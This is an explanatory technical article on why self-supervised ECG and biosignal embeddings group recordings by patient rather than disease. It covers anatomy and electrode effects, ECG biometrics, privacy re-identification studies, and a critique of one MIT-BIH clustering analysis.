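# Why unsupervised embeddings of ECGs and other biosignals group recordings by patient instead of disease

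## ECG recordings, embeddings and shortcuts

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Hospitals and wearable monitors produce far more ECGs than cardiologists have time to label, so researchers train software, without giving it any diagnoses, to turn each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar recordings should get similar embeddings, so researchers can search for new forms of a disease by looking for groups among them. But recordings often group by patient, regardless of diagnosis, and an apparent subtype of disease may consist of recordings from only one patient or a few.

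In *ICENTIA11K*, Tan, Androz and colleagues (2019) released a public dataset of ECGs from 11,000 patients, most of them in Ontario, who had worn a small chest monitor for up to two weeks. The dataset includes labels for about 2.77 billion heartbeats. The team wanted better automatic detection of known arrhythmias, which are disturbances of the heart's rhythm. They were also early in explicitly stating the hope that other researchers would discover unknown subtypes by studying how the recordings cluster.

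In an initial analysis, Tan and colleagues compressed 40,000 stretches of ECG, each about eight seconds long, plotted them on a plane and saw "two clusters of PVC that we can interpret as two different morphologies". A PVC, or premature ventricular contraction, is an early beat that starts in one of the heart's lower chambers. Their interpretation is plausible because the beat's shape depends on which chamber it starts in. But the plot was coloured by beat type, not by patient, and they note that a patient's record as a whole captures things like probe placement and patient-specific noise. The sample came from a thousand or more people, so neither cluster is likely to be a single person, but two groups of people, say with differently placed monitors, could have produced the same picture. Beats from the same person clearly clustered together when Vazifeh and Fleischer (2025), in *Manifold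 Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, mapped a smaller collection of 40 recordings without labels.

Researchers are still searching for disease subtypes, sometimes with study designs that rule out the simplest form of the problem, a cluster made up of one person's repeated recordings. In *Deriving novel atrial fibrillation phenotypes using a tree-based artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography approach*, Gurnani, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) sorted patients with atrial fibrillation, a common arrhythmia, into five groups that differ in their later risk of disease. They used one ECG from each of 20,291 patients and left out the same patients' other 338,242 ECGs, nearly 17 per patient.

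### What the recordings contain

A lead is the voltage between two points on the body as it changes over time. The standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes, four on the limbs and six on the chest, to produce twelve leads, each a view of the heart from a different angle. Three of the twelve can be calculated from others. Many wearable monitors, including the one used to record Icentia11K, record a single lead.

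Each heartbeat appears on an ECG as a sequence of deflections. The P wave marks the electrical activation of the atria, the upper chambers of the heart. The QRS complex, usually the tallest feature, marks the activation of the ventricles, which pump blood to the lungs and the body. The T wave marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia* (Oporto, Mauricio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signal typically spans about 2 millivolts and a cycle lasts about a second, though both vary between individuals and conditions.

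Annotators label ECGs at two levels. A beat label, such as "normal" or "premature", applies to one heartbeat. A rhythm label applies to a longer stretch, such as ten seconds of atrial fibrillation, in which the gaps between beats are irregular and distinct P waves are missing. The two levels require different information. A premature beat from the atria can have the same shape as a normal one and differ only in coming too early, so a model that sees the beat without its neighbours has almost no information to tell the two apart.

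Two other signals raise the same problem. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Photoplethysmography (PPG), which most smartwatches use, shines light into the skin and measures how blood volume changes with each pulse.

### From recording to embedding

In the Icentia11K experiments, an eight-second stretch of ECG is a row of 2,049 voltage measurements. An encoder is a model that converts such a row into an embedding. One encoder that Tan and colleagues tried was the first half of an autoencoder. It compresses the 2,049 measurements into 100 numbers, which are the embedding, and the second half rebuilds the signal from them. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt signal as close as possible to the original. It doesn't use diagnoses, and the score depends only on how accurately the model rebuilds the signal, including the height of that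 person's QRS complex.

This kind of training is self-supervised, meaning that the training task is made from the data itself instead of from expert labels. Masked modelling hides part of a recording and trains the model to fill it in. Contrastive training takes two pieces or altered copies of a recording and moves their embeddings closer together, while moving the embeddings of other recordings further away. An encoder trained this way on a very large collection and reused for many later tasks is called a foundation model. *PACE-ECG* (2026) gives the usual argument for foundation models in medicine, which is that expert labels are scarce and expensive, whereas clinical archives of ECGs are large.

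Researchers often freeze the encoder, meaning they use it without further training, and fit a small model to its embeddings. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a recording from its frozen embedding. If the probe succeeds on recordings it has not seen, the property can be read from the embedding. A *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier, which is simpler still, finds the *k* labelled embeddings closest to a new one and takes a vote among their labels.

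Tan and colleagues used *k* = 3 and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Guessing among three classes gives 0.33. Their best embeddings scored 0.65 on beat type when the classifier had 20,000 stretches, and the same embeddings scored 0.34 on rhythm. Neighbours in the embedding space had similarly shaped beats but almost nothing in common in rhythm, which would not have been apparent from a glance at the clusters.

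Clustering uses no labels at all. A clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into groups so that members of a group lie closer to one another than to outsiders. A common measure of success is the silhouette score. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster; the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

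and the average over all points runs from −1 to 1, with high values for compact, well-separated groups. Nothing in the formula concerns what the groups have in common. Twelve recordings of one patient will score as well as twelve patients with one disease, if they lie as close together.

### What a two-dimensional map preserves

People usually view 100-dimensional embeddings by projecting them onto a plane. The literature also calls the resulting picture an embedding, so "map" is clearer. Three methods produce most of these maps, and each discards different information.

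Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and projects everything onto the first two. It preserves large-scale layout well, but two points that coincide on the plane may lie far apart along the third direction or the tenth, and sometimes most of the variation lies outside that plane. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human genome dataset in which the first two components capture only 5.8% of the variation.

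t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together at the expense of preserving large distances. UMAP does much the same but attracts neighbours more strongly, so its clusters look tighter. The distance between two clusters on either kind of map therefore means little. The genome data contain a close parallel to the ECG problem. t-SNE placed some of the genomes in tiny clusters, each a single family of parents and children. The map correctly placed relatives near each other, but someone without the family records could easily have mistaken the clusters for populations.

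The apparent depth of the gaps is a separate matter, and here there is a proof. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that for any clustered dataset there is another with a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes and exactly the same t-SNE maps. The reason fits in one line. For each point *i*, t-SNE converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into shares of neighbourliness,

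$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets how wide a neighbourhood to consider. Add the same constant *C* to every squared distance and the top of the fraction shrinks by the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. So does every term at the bottom, and the factor cancels. With a large enough *C* all points are almost equally far from one another, yet the map still has its islands. The order of the neighbours survives this operation; the size of the gaps does not. An island for every patient on a t-SNE map is therefore decent evidence that a recording's nearest neighbours come from the same person, and poor evidence of how far apart the patients are.

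Because of distortions like these, De Bodt and colleagues recommend clustering the higher-dimensional data instead of the map, and colouring the points by other recorded information, such as the place and time of sample collection. For ECGs, the obvious addition is the patient number.

### Shortcuts, with and without labels

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location and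 ignored shape. Testing it only on pictures with the original arrangement would not have revealed this.

In their medical example, a pneumonia classifier did well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and because some hospitals had many more pneumonia cases than others, this was enough for a respectable score. The same can happen with ECGs if a model recognizes the patient from the electrode position or the shape of the QRS complex and uses that to predict the disease.

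In both examples, the labels reward the shortcut, and a sceptic knows which task to test. In self-supervised learning, the encoder is trained before anyone has chosen a task, and its embeddings can capture whatever helps it rebuild or match recordings, including patient identity. When someone later fits a diagnostic classifier to the frozen embeddings, the cue is already there, and rebalancing the diagnostic labels does not change the encoder. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) warn from their work on image models that many downstream models can inherit a single encoder's flaw.

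Whether encoding patient identity is a flaw depends on the embedding's purpose. *The Impact of Temporal Context Length and Encoding Strategies* (2026) treats it as a strength of an ECG encoder when a search for similar recordings returns others from the same patient, and mentions subgroup discovery as one possible use for such embeddings.

### State labels and trait labels

How well a person's identity predicts a label depends on how the label is distributed over people. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) uses an EEG dataset in which 36 people each contributed one recording at rest and one during mental arithmetic. Rest or arithmetic is a state label, meaning that it changes within one person, so knowing whose recording it is doesn't help predict which of the two it is. Another of the paper's datasets has one recording from each of 65 people, 36 with Alzheimer's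 disease and 29 without. The diagnosis is a trait label, meaning that it is fixed for each person in the data, so identity determines it completely.

The same illness can supply both trait and state labels. Every patient in the study by Gurnani and colleagues had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a trait in those data, but only 5,621 of the 20,291 ECGs were recorded during fibrillation. The other 14,670 showed a normal rhythm. A patient's identity is far more informative about whether they have the disease than about whether they are in the arrhythmia during a given recording. Many state labels can still be partly predicted from identity. One patient may have thousands of premature beats in a week and another almost none, so recognising the patient makes it easier to guess whether a beat is premature.

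Keeping the test patients out of the training data does not remove the ambiguity when the label is a trait. A classifier cannot recognise people who were not in its training data, but it can use stable bodily characteristics that happen to be more common among the patients than among the healthy volunteers in that cohort. Lin and colleagues point out that a high score could therefore reflect a real marker of disease, these incidental characteristics, or a mixture that the classifier does not separate.

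### Readable, dominant, relied upon

Papers on this problem make claims of three different strengths, and evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

The weakest claim is that a probe can identify the patient from the embedding. This is easy to achieve and proves little by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language models, cites studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from models with random weights. It also describes an experiment in which a probe recovered a property that was of no use for the model's original task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, similarly notes that an embedding can hold information that no later computation uses.

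Dominance is a claim about quantity. Identity dominates an embedding when differences between patients account for much of the total variation, and the patient variance fraction expresses this as a number:

$$\frac{\sum_p n_p\,\lVert \bar z_p-\bar z\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of recording *i*, $\bar z_p$ is the average embedding of patient *p*, who has $n_p$ recordings, and $\bar z$ is the average over all recordings. With two recordings per patient, random numbers would already give a fraction of about one half, so Lin and colleagues compare their result with the value for random data.

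A classifier relies on an identity cue if its output would change when the cue changed and the disease stayed the same. Neither a successful probe nor a high variance fraction establishes this, because a linear classifier with enough varied training data can give almost no weight to the directions in which patients differ most and use a low-variance direction that tracks the disease. Showing reliance requires altering or removing the cue and measuring how the predictions change.

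In their ordinary form, clustering and nearest-neighbour methods compare recordings by distance over the whole embedding, with no training step that could give less weight to the directions that encode patient identity. If differences between patients account for most of that distance, the clusters will tend to follow patients. The dominance of identity is therefore enough to undermine a search for disease subtypes, but showing that it undermines a trained diagnostic classifier takes separate evidence that the classifier relies on identity.

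## What makes a heartbeat recording individual

An encoder can capture a patient's identity only if the recording contains identifying information. ECGs contain a good deal of it, partly because of how current travels from the heart to the skin.

### From the heart to the skin

With each beat, a wave of electrical activation passes through the heart muscle. Current flows at the front of the wave, where activated cells border on resting ones, and electrodes pick up its faint effect on the skin. Mincholé, Zacur and colleagues (2019), in *MRI-Based Computational Torso/Biventricular Multiscale Models to Investigate the Impact of Anatomical Variability*, computed the voltage at an electrode in position *e* as

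$$\phi(e)=\int_\Omega -D\,\nabla V_m(r)\cdot\nabla\frac{1}{\lVert r-e\rVert}\,dr$$

Here $\Omega$ is the muscle of the ventricles, $V_m(r)$ is the voltage across the cell membranes at point *r*, and *D* describes how readily current spreads in each direction. The first gradient is large only at the front of the wave. The second shrinks with the square of the distance to the electrode and depends on direction. Each electrode therefore records a weighted sum of the whole wave, and the weights depend on the chest. Two hearts that activate in the same way will produce different ECGs if they differ in shape or sit differently in the body.

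To test how anatomy affects each lead, the team scanned five healthy people and simulated each heart in each torso, then rotated and shifted the hearts, for a total of 265 combinations. All the simulated hearts activated from equivalent starting points and at the same speed along the inner surface. In the limb leads, the shape of the QRS complex depended mostly on the shape of the ventricles. In V1 to V4, the chest leads nearest the breastbone, it depended mostly on the torso and the heart's position inside it. The QRS complex lasted about 0.12 milliseconds longer for each extra cubic centimetre of muscle, a difference of roughly 11 milliseconds between the smallest heart and the largest. The torso hardly affected its duration. Larger torsos made the waves smaller because the electrodes were farther from the heart.

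In an older experiment, MacLeod, Ni and colleagues isolated the effect of position by suspending a dog's heart in a tank shaped like an adolescent's chest and moving it up to six centimetres in one-centimetre steps (*Effects of Heart Position on the Body-Surface ECG*, 2000). The voltages on the heart's own surface stayed nearly the same, but those on the tank wall changed, with some peaks growing four- or five-fold. These changes easily exceeded the thresholds that doctors use to tell a diseased heart from a healthy one. In *Heart position and orientation in forward and inverse electrocardiography*, Huiskamp and van Oosterom calculated that moving the heart by only about half a centimetre can change the height of the QRS complex by tenths of a millivolt, in a signal that spans about two millivolts.

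The classic estimate of how much geometry contributes to differences between people's ECGs comes from *Geometrical aspects of the interindividual variability of multilead ECG recordings* (Hoekema, Uijen and Van Oosterom, 2001). It measures variability as the standard deviation between people divided by the root-mean-square size of the signal. For healthy people, the paper estimates the total at 0.52, the part due to geometry at 0.40 and the part due to the heart's electrical properties at about 0.33. Independent sources of variation add as squares, and 0.40² + 0.33² is about 0.52², so geometry would account for roughly 60% of the variance. This estimate is based on 25 people, and the totals vary between samples and leads. *The effect of precordial lead displacement on ECG morphology* reports between-person values for the QRS complex from 0.64 in V6 to 0.89 in V3.

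Hoekema and colleagues also tried to remove the geometric part by calculating the heart's electrical activity from the voltages measured on the skin. This reduced that part from 0.40 to 0.06 in simulated ECGs, but they could not show a reduction in measured ones.

The electrical part includes the direction of the muscle fibres, the behaviour of the cells' ion channels, and the Purkinje fibres, a network that carries activation quickly to the inner walls of the ventricles. Mincholé and colleagues deliberately kept all three the same in every simulation, so their results leave out a real source of differences between people.

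Age, sex and physical training affect both parts. Women's QRS complexes are on average several milliseconds shorter than men's, and smaller hearts explain half of the gap or more. Athletes tend to have larger hearts with thicker walls, which, according to *Biometric Recognition*, a 2023 review of ECG recording methods, raise the voltage of the QRS complex and lower the resting heart rate. (In EEG, the smooth "1/f" background of the spectrum is one carrier of identity.)

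### Electrodes, devices and sessions

In the formula above, the positions of the heart and the electrode appear only as the difference *r* − *e*. A chest electrode placed two centimetres too low therefore has nearly the same effect on its lead as a heart that sits two centimetres higher, so a model given only the voltages can hardly distinguish the two.

*Intraindividual variability in electrocardiograms* (Schijvenaars, van Herpen and Kors, 2008) calls electrode placement the most confusing technical reason why one person's ECGs differ. In women, staff often put the chest electrodes under the breast instead of at the standard landmarks, which may make placement less repeatable. Recordings also vary with the device's sampling rate, filters and voltage scale, and between sessions with skin preparation and the batch of electrodes.

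These sources last for very different lengths of time. The shape of the heart and its conduction pathways are the most durable, changing slowly with age or suddenly with disease. The heart's position is stable on average but shifts with posture and every breath, and the chest around it changes over the years as the patient's weight changes. Electrode placement is fixed during a session but differs at the next. The device stays the same if the patient returns to the same clinic and the clinic hasn't replaced it.

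Many datasets contain a single session per patient, cut into hundreds or thousands of segments. Anything constant throughout the session is then also constant for the patient, so no analysis of those data alone can separate the effects of the person's body from those of electrode placement. Even two weeks of recording in Icentia11K may count as one session, as long as the monitor stays in place.

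### Recognising people by their heartbeat

Researchers in ECG biometrics, who try to identify people by their heartbeat, have measured how well individual differences persist from one session to the next. The first such study, by Biel and colleagues in 2001, used 30 measurements from the 12-lead ECGs of 20 people. *CrossStateECG* (2025) reports that measurements from a single lead were enough to identify them.

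Researchers in the field mainly use two scores. In verification, a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and its equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where it rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones. Guessing gives 50%. In identification, the system searches a whole collection for the recording closest to a given one, and Rank@1 is the share of searches in which this nearest neighbour comes from the same patient.

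Results from a single session overstate how reliably heartbeats identify people over time. *Heartbeats in the Wild* (2020) cites a study with equal error rates below 7% within a session and "below 20%" across gaps of up to six months. *A Key to Your Heart* (2019) reports a rate of 9.7% over a longer period for 49 people using a consumer monitor.

In *Learning Cardiac Features*, Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues (2026) compared how well people can be recognized from their heartbeats within a session and across sessions. They used recordings from 1,651 patients who had taken cycling tests at a hospital in Marseille, 128 of them more than once. They trained networks to classify whether two heartbeats came from the same person, then tested them on other patients. Their best system, which averages the outputs of eight networks, one per lead, had an equal error rate of 1.0% within a session and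 5.6% across sessions, which were a median of 346 days apart.

A single network given all eight leads together did almost as well within a session, with an error of 1.7%, but its error rose to 16.4% across sessions. Thiebaud and colleagues suspect that it had learned the arrangement of the electrodes, which affects the relations between leads. Averaging eight networks would improve the result in any case, so that could explain part of the difference. But a network given only lead II also beat the joint one across sessions, with an error of 13.5%, which is hard to explain unless the joint network had learned something about the session.

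Some papers also report accuracies of 99% or more across sessions. Thiebaud and colleagues point out that the networks in these papers had trained on the first session of the same people they later identified.

*ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (Scagnetto, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Scagnetto trained a network on 11,647 patients in Trieste and used only ECGs taken at least 30 days apart. Rank@1, the share of recordings whose closest match came from the same patient, was 0.95 for about 20,700 other patients from Trieste, 0.83 for 63,895 patients in a Boston collection and 0.69 for 118,756 in Atlanta. The Trieste data had the advantage of coming from one type of machine, and outlying recordings had been removed. Scagnetto also cites Melzi and colleagues, who reached 96% accuracy on an earlier collection of about 56,000 people.

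| Study and data | People tested | Time between recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiebaud and colleagues, exercise tests | 262 | same session | equal error rate 1.0% |
| Same, repeated tests | 64 | median 346 days | 5.6% |
| Same, public 12-lead collection (PTB) | 113 | median 4 days | 2.1% |
| Same, one lead from the fingers (CYBHi) | 63 | median 104 days | 3.9% |
| Same, one lead from the fingers (Heartprint) | 78 | median 4.3 years | 10.0% |
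| Scagnetto, Boston | 14,521 | 1 year; 5 years | Rank@1 0.79; 0.64 |
| Same, Atlanta | 14,763 | 1 year; 5 years | Rank@1 0.69; 0.56 |

How easily a patient can be re-identified from an ECG depends as much on the number of recordings per patient as on the number of patients. In samples from Atlanta with two ECGs per patient, Rank@1 fell from 0.75 among 500 patients to 0.66 among 7,000. With seven ECGs per patient, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.88. Patients with the most recordings are therefore the easiest to re-identify, and probably also the most likely to form their own clusters.

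Scagnetto and Thiebaud and colleagues trained their networks to recognise people. Their results show that the signal contains identifying information that persists across years, but an encoder trained without patient labels may capture less of it.

### Heart rate, posture, ageing and disease

Early studies suggested that exercise makes people much harder to recognise from their ECGs. In one that Thiebaud and colleagues cite, a system using resting recordings as its reference recognised only about 60% of people right after exertion, but over 90% within a minute. In another, accuracy was 99.7% when resting recordings were compared with each other and 17.5% when they were compared with exercise recordings. These studies had between 20 and 70 participants.

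The effect of exercise shrinks with more data. In the Marseille tests, the average heart rate rose from 85 beats per minute at rest to 136 at peak effort, but matching a peak beat to a resting beat from the same session gave an equal error rate of only 1.7%. The rate was 7.8% when the two beats came from different sessions, and comparing peak beats across sessions was no better, at 8.1%. A new session therefore raised the error rate more than exercise did. Thiebaud and colleagues had also scaled every beat to the same overall amplitude, so their networks must have relied on shape.

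Posture and breathing change the ECG mainly by moving the heart. MacLeod and colleagues describe a study of 36 healthy people by Sutherland and colleagues, in which the largest changes came from standing up or lying down and from extreme changes in lung volume. Based on a comparison with the dog heart they studied, MacLeod and colleagues attributed most of these changes to geometry.

The effect of ageing is harder to isolate. Scagnetto's Rank@1 fell by 13 to 14 percentage points as the gap between recordings grew from one year to five, with the number of patients held constant. Every pair in that test involved newly placed electrodes, so the further decline presumably comes from hospitals replacing their machines or from changes in the patients' bodies, which include weight change and new illness as well as ageing.

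Researchers have largely yet to measure how a new disease affects a person's recognisability, and Scagnetto names this as the next step. The effect surely depends on the disease. A block in one of the main conduction branches reroutes the activation and can reshape the QRS complex in every lead. A past heart attack, by contrast, is associated with a QRS complex only a few milliseconds longer on average, less than the 11-millisecond difference between the smallest and largest healthy hearts in the simulations by Mincholé and colleagues. If an embedding reflects such differences in proportion to their size, two healthy people can easily lie farther apart than one person before and after falling ill.

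### Two adults, one month

The biometric networks learned from patient labels. *Stability and Individuality of ECG Foundation Model Embeddings* (Akalin and Domanska-Akalin, 2026) instead examined a general-purpose model, using a frozen encoder from ECGFounder, which was trained on more than 10 million recordings. A healthy man and a healthy woman from the same household each recorded a 30-second ECG every day for 20 to 30 days, seated and at rest, with the same portable six-lead device.

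For each day, Akalin and Domanska-Akalin measured how far each person's embedding had drifted from that person's average. The drift always stayed well below the average distance between the two people, and every recording was closer to its own person's average than to the other's. The model's predicted probabilities for various rhythms and diseases also separated the two people, though less tightly.

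The shared device and routine make it unlikely that equipment explains the result, but a study of two people supports few broader conclusions. The participants were a man and a woman, who probably differed in heart and chest size and may have been unusually easy to tell apart. A permutation test gave *p* < 0.0001, but it treats the daily recordings as the sample, so it establishes only that these two people differ, not how far apart people typically are. In a larger group, each person's recordings would lie closer to those of the most similar other person, as Scagnetto's falling scores illustrate. Because both participants were healthy, the study can't compare the effects of identity and disease. ECGFounder also learned from diagnostic labels, so its training wasn't purely unsupervised.

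### Re-identifying people in shared data

If a heartbeat identifies a person, removing the name from an ECG does not make it anonymous. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who holds some named ECGs and looks for the same people in an anonymous collection, in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*. They pooled five public datasets with just over 100 people in total. Their headline accuracy is 85%, but it drops to 74% in the scenario they consider realistic, where the attacker doesn't know who is in the collection. At the best confidence threshold, the attack wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to someone and missed 12.8% of the people it should have found.

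The conditions favoured the attacker because the recordings being matched came from the same datasets, with no reported time gap between them. In the largest of the five datasets, nearly everyone has a single half-hour recording, so the electrodes and device matched as well as the person. Scagnetto's results are better evidence of the risk in a hospital archive, although every patient searched for in that study was also guaranteed to be in the collection.

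A trained encoder can also reveal information about the people in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker with someone's ECG could tell if that person had been in the training data. They trained two contrastive and two masked encoders on each of five datasets, then measured how close a person's average embedding was to those of known participants. They scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random participant above a random outsider, which is 0.5 for guessing.

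With the contrastive encoders, the attack was perfect in two cohorts of about 15 people each. In the two largest datasets, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.69 across all four encoders. For the masked encoders, the attack sometimes worked better on reconstruction errors than on embeddings. In one small cohort, the AUC was 0.94 with the errors and 0.75 with the embeddings.

The perfect scores are weak evidence about individuals. All the outsiders came from other datasets, recorded with different monitors and at different original sampling rates, so, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, an encoder that only told devices apart could have produced the same scores. A cleaner test would be to hold out some people from the same dataset and check whether the attacker could still tell them from the participants.

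## A map of heartbeats from 40 recordings

A network trained to recognise people by their heartbeats can often still do so years later. Vazifeh and Fleischer, at Princeton University, studied how heartbeats group without any such training. They used each beat's waveform, a row of 256 voltages, as its embedding, without an encoder, and made their maps by comparing these rows directly. Any grouping by patient must therefore come from the recordings themselves and from the way the beats were cut and compared.

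### The recordings and their labels

The heartbeats come from a public collection of 48 two-channel recordings, each about half an hour long, from 47 people (Moody and Mark, *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, 2005). Boston's Beth Israel Hospital made the recordings between 1975 and 1979 with portable tape recorders, and PhysioNet, an online archive of medical signals, now distributes them. According to PhysioNet's *Introduction* to the database, its compilers drew 23 recordings at random from more than 4,000 and chose the other 25 for their rare but clinically important disturbances. Two cardiologists labelled each recording independently and then settled their disagreements.

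Vazifeh and Fleischer kept the 40 recordings that have the same two leads, V1 and MLII. MLII is a version of limb lead II that uses electrodes on the chest. All eight recordings they dropped came from the random group, so 25 of the remaining 40 had been selected because something about them was unusual. Recordings 201 and 202 come from the same man, so the 40 recordings represent 39 people.

They reduced more than 20 labels to a handful by using the beat classes of the AAMI, an American standards body for medical instruments. These classes depend mainly on where a beat starts. The "normal" class includes beats that start in the usual place but spread abnormally, as in bundle branch block, the failure of one of the heart's main conduction branches. An ectopic beat starts in the wrong place, either in the ventricles or above them. In a fusion beat, a normal and a ventricular activation collide.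 The "unknown" class includes beats that a pacemaker sets off.

The table combines Vazifeh and Fleischer's totals with the counts for each recording in PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory*.

| Class | Items | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79,607 | nearly every recording; 13,798 are bundle branch block beats from eight people |
| Ventricular ectopic | 7,136 | 17 recordings have more than 100 premature ventricular beats each |
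| Unknown | 3,893 | all but 15 from two men with pacemakers (107 and 217) |
| Other | 2,987 | mostly marks for noise, comments and changes of rhythm |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 2,700 | about half from one woman (232) |
| Fusion | 794 | more than 90% from two people (208 and 213) |

Ventricular ectopic beats are the only abnormal class spread over many patients. Each of the other abnormal classes comes largely from one or two patients, so a cluster of that class will also tend to be a cluster of those patients' beats.

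The items in the "other" class are not heartbeats in the ordinary sense. In *Verification and comparison of MIT-BIH arrhythmia database based on number of beats*, Khalaf and Mohammed (2021) found that 71% of the methods they reviewed used a wrong beat count for this database, often because researchers had counted other marks in the annotation files as beats. Their tables list 97,197 annotations of all kinds for the 40 recordings. Leaving out the first and last in each recording, which lack a neighbour on one side, gives 97,117, the same number of "heartbeats" that Vazifeh and Fleischer report. So about 3% of the points on Vazifeh and Fleischer's maps mark something other than a heartbeat.

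### From a beat to a point

For each annotated peak, Vazifeh and Fleischer cut out a window that began one-third of the way back to the previous peak and ended two-thirds of the way to the next. They stretched or compressed each window to 256 points. To remove slow drift from breathing and electrode movement, they subtracted a copy smoothed with a median filter 127 points wide. They then mapped each lead separately in two dimensions with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, using the PCA layout as the starting point for t-SNE and UMAP.

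The window brings timing into what looks like a comparison of shapes. If *a* is the interval before a beat and *b* the interval after it, the peak lands at the fraction

$$\frac{a}{a+2b}$$

of the window. In a regular rhythm that is one-third, or about point 85. If a beat comes 0.6 seconds after the previous one and a full second before the next, its peak lands near point 59. A premature atrial beat can therefore stand apart from normal beats on these maps even if the two have the same shape.

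Heart rate also affects the window. A QRS complex that lasts 0.1 seconds fills 10% of the window at 60 beats per minute but 17% at 100. During normal rhythm, the rate stayed between 101 and 113 in recording 213 and between 55 and 83 in recording 121. Identical QRS complexes from these two people would have different widths after resampling. Patients may be separated on the maps partly because of how fast their hearts happened to beat during that half hour.

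### All the beats together

On the PCA map of lead MLII, most beats formed one central mass, and only a few outlying clouds belonged to single patients. The t-SNE and UMAP maps broke up into islands. When Vazifeh and Fleischer coloured the points by recording number, they found that most of the distinct islands were individual recordings. They concluded that a person's own signal was "a stronger attractor" than the type of beat.

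To measure this, they applied a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier to the maps, with *k* ranging from 11 to 201. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, it identified the correct recording at least 80% of the time; the first version of the paper gave 90%. Always guessing the longest recording would be right only 3.5% of the time, so this is strong evidence that a point's neighbours on the map mostly come from the same recording. They also had the classifier predict each patient's sex, but sex is a trait label, so any classifier that recognises the recording can also predict the patient's sex.

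A score called trustworthiness seems to contradict this result. It measures whether neighbours on the map were also neighbours in the original data:

$$T = 1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_i}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr)$$

Here *n* is the number of points, and $U_i$ contains the false neighbours of *i*, which are among its *k* nearest points on the map but not in the original data. The rank $r(i,j)$ is 1 for the point closest to *i* in the original data, 2 for the next closest, and so on. A map with no false neighbours scores 1. On a map unrelated to the data, nearly all *k* neighbours are false and their average rank is about *n*/2. The double sum is then about $n^2k/2$, the factor in front is about $1/(n^2k)$, and *T* is about 0.5.

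The maps of all 40 recordings scored only about 0.5, while the same methods scored at least 0.95 on the beats of single patients. A score of 0.5 would mean that the neighbourhoods in the combined maps are no better than random, but the recording could not have been identified from a random map four times in five. A miscalculated score seems more likely than a meaningless map, but the mismatch is a reason not to read fine detail into the islands.

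### How much of the 95% comes from knowing the recording

The classifier did even better on beat classes, with over 95% accuracy on both the t-SNE and UMAP maps. But this task is much easier, because about 82% of the items are "normal" and a classifier that always answered "normal" would score about 82%. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the maps reflect disease more than identity.

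Patient identity raises that floor further. By the published counts, a classifier that used only the identity of the recording, and always predicted that recording's most common class, would be right about 87% of the time. It would predict "unknown" for the two men with pacemakers, "supraventricular" for recording 232 and "normal" for everyone else. The remaining eight percentage points require information about the beats themselves. So the maps capture beat type as well as identity, and an island that belongs to one patient can have its normal beats at one end and its premature beats at the other.

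Vazifeh and Fleischer do not state how they divided the beats between the classifier's reference set and its test set. Unless they kept whole recordings together when they divided the finished map, a test beat can be classified by other beats from its own recording. Each recording supplies about 1,800 to 3,400 points, so all 201 neighbours that vote on a beat can come from the same half hour. The 95% is therefore mainly evidence that a beat resembles others of its type from the same person. It does not measure how well the method would classify a new patient's beats, and testing on patients who are also in the reference set can greatly inflate accuracy.

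They also argue that, because patients are separated on the maps, a diagnostic model trained on some people may be ineffective on others. The maps cannot support that conclusion, because they weigh all 256 voltages by a fixed rule, while a trained classifier learns how to weigh them.

### One patient at a time

Vazifeh and Fleischer's own answer to the differences between patients was to map each recording separately. With only one person's beats on the map, identity cannot separate them, and differences between types of beat become easier to see. They scored these maps by whether a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier could tell normal beats from abnormal ones. The median accuracy over the 40 recordings was at least 98%, and the median F1 score was at least 85%. F1 is

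$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of abnormal beats correctly found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number missed. It is more informative than accuracy when abnormal beats are rare, because it gives no credit for the many normal beats that the classifier gets right.

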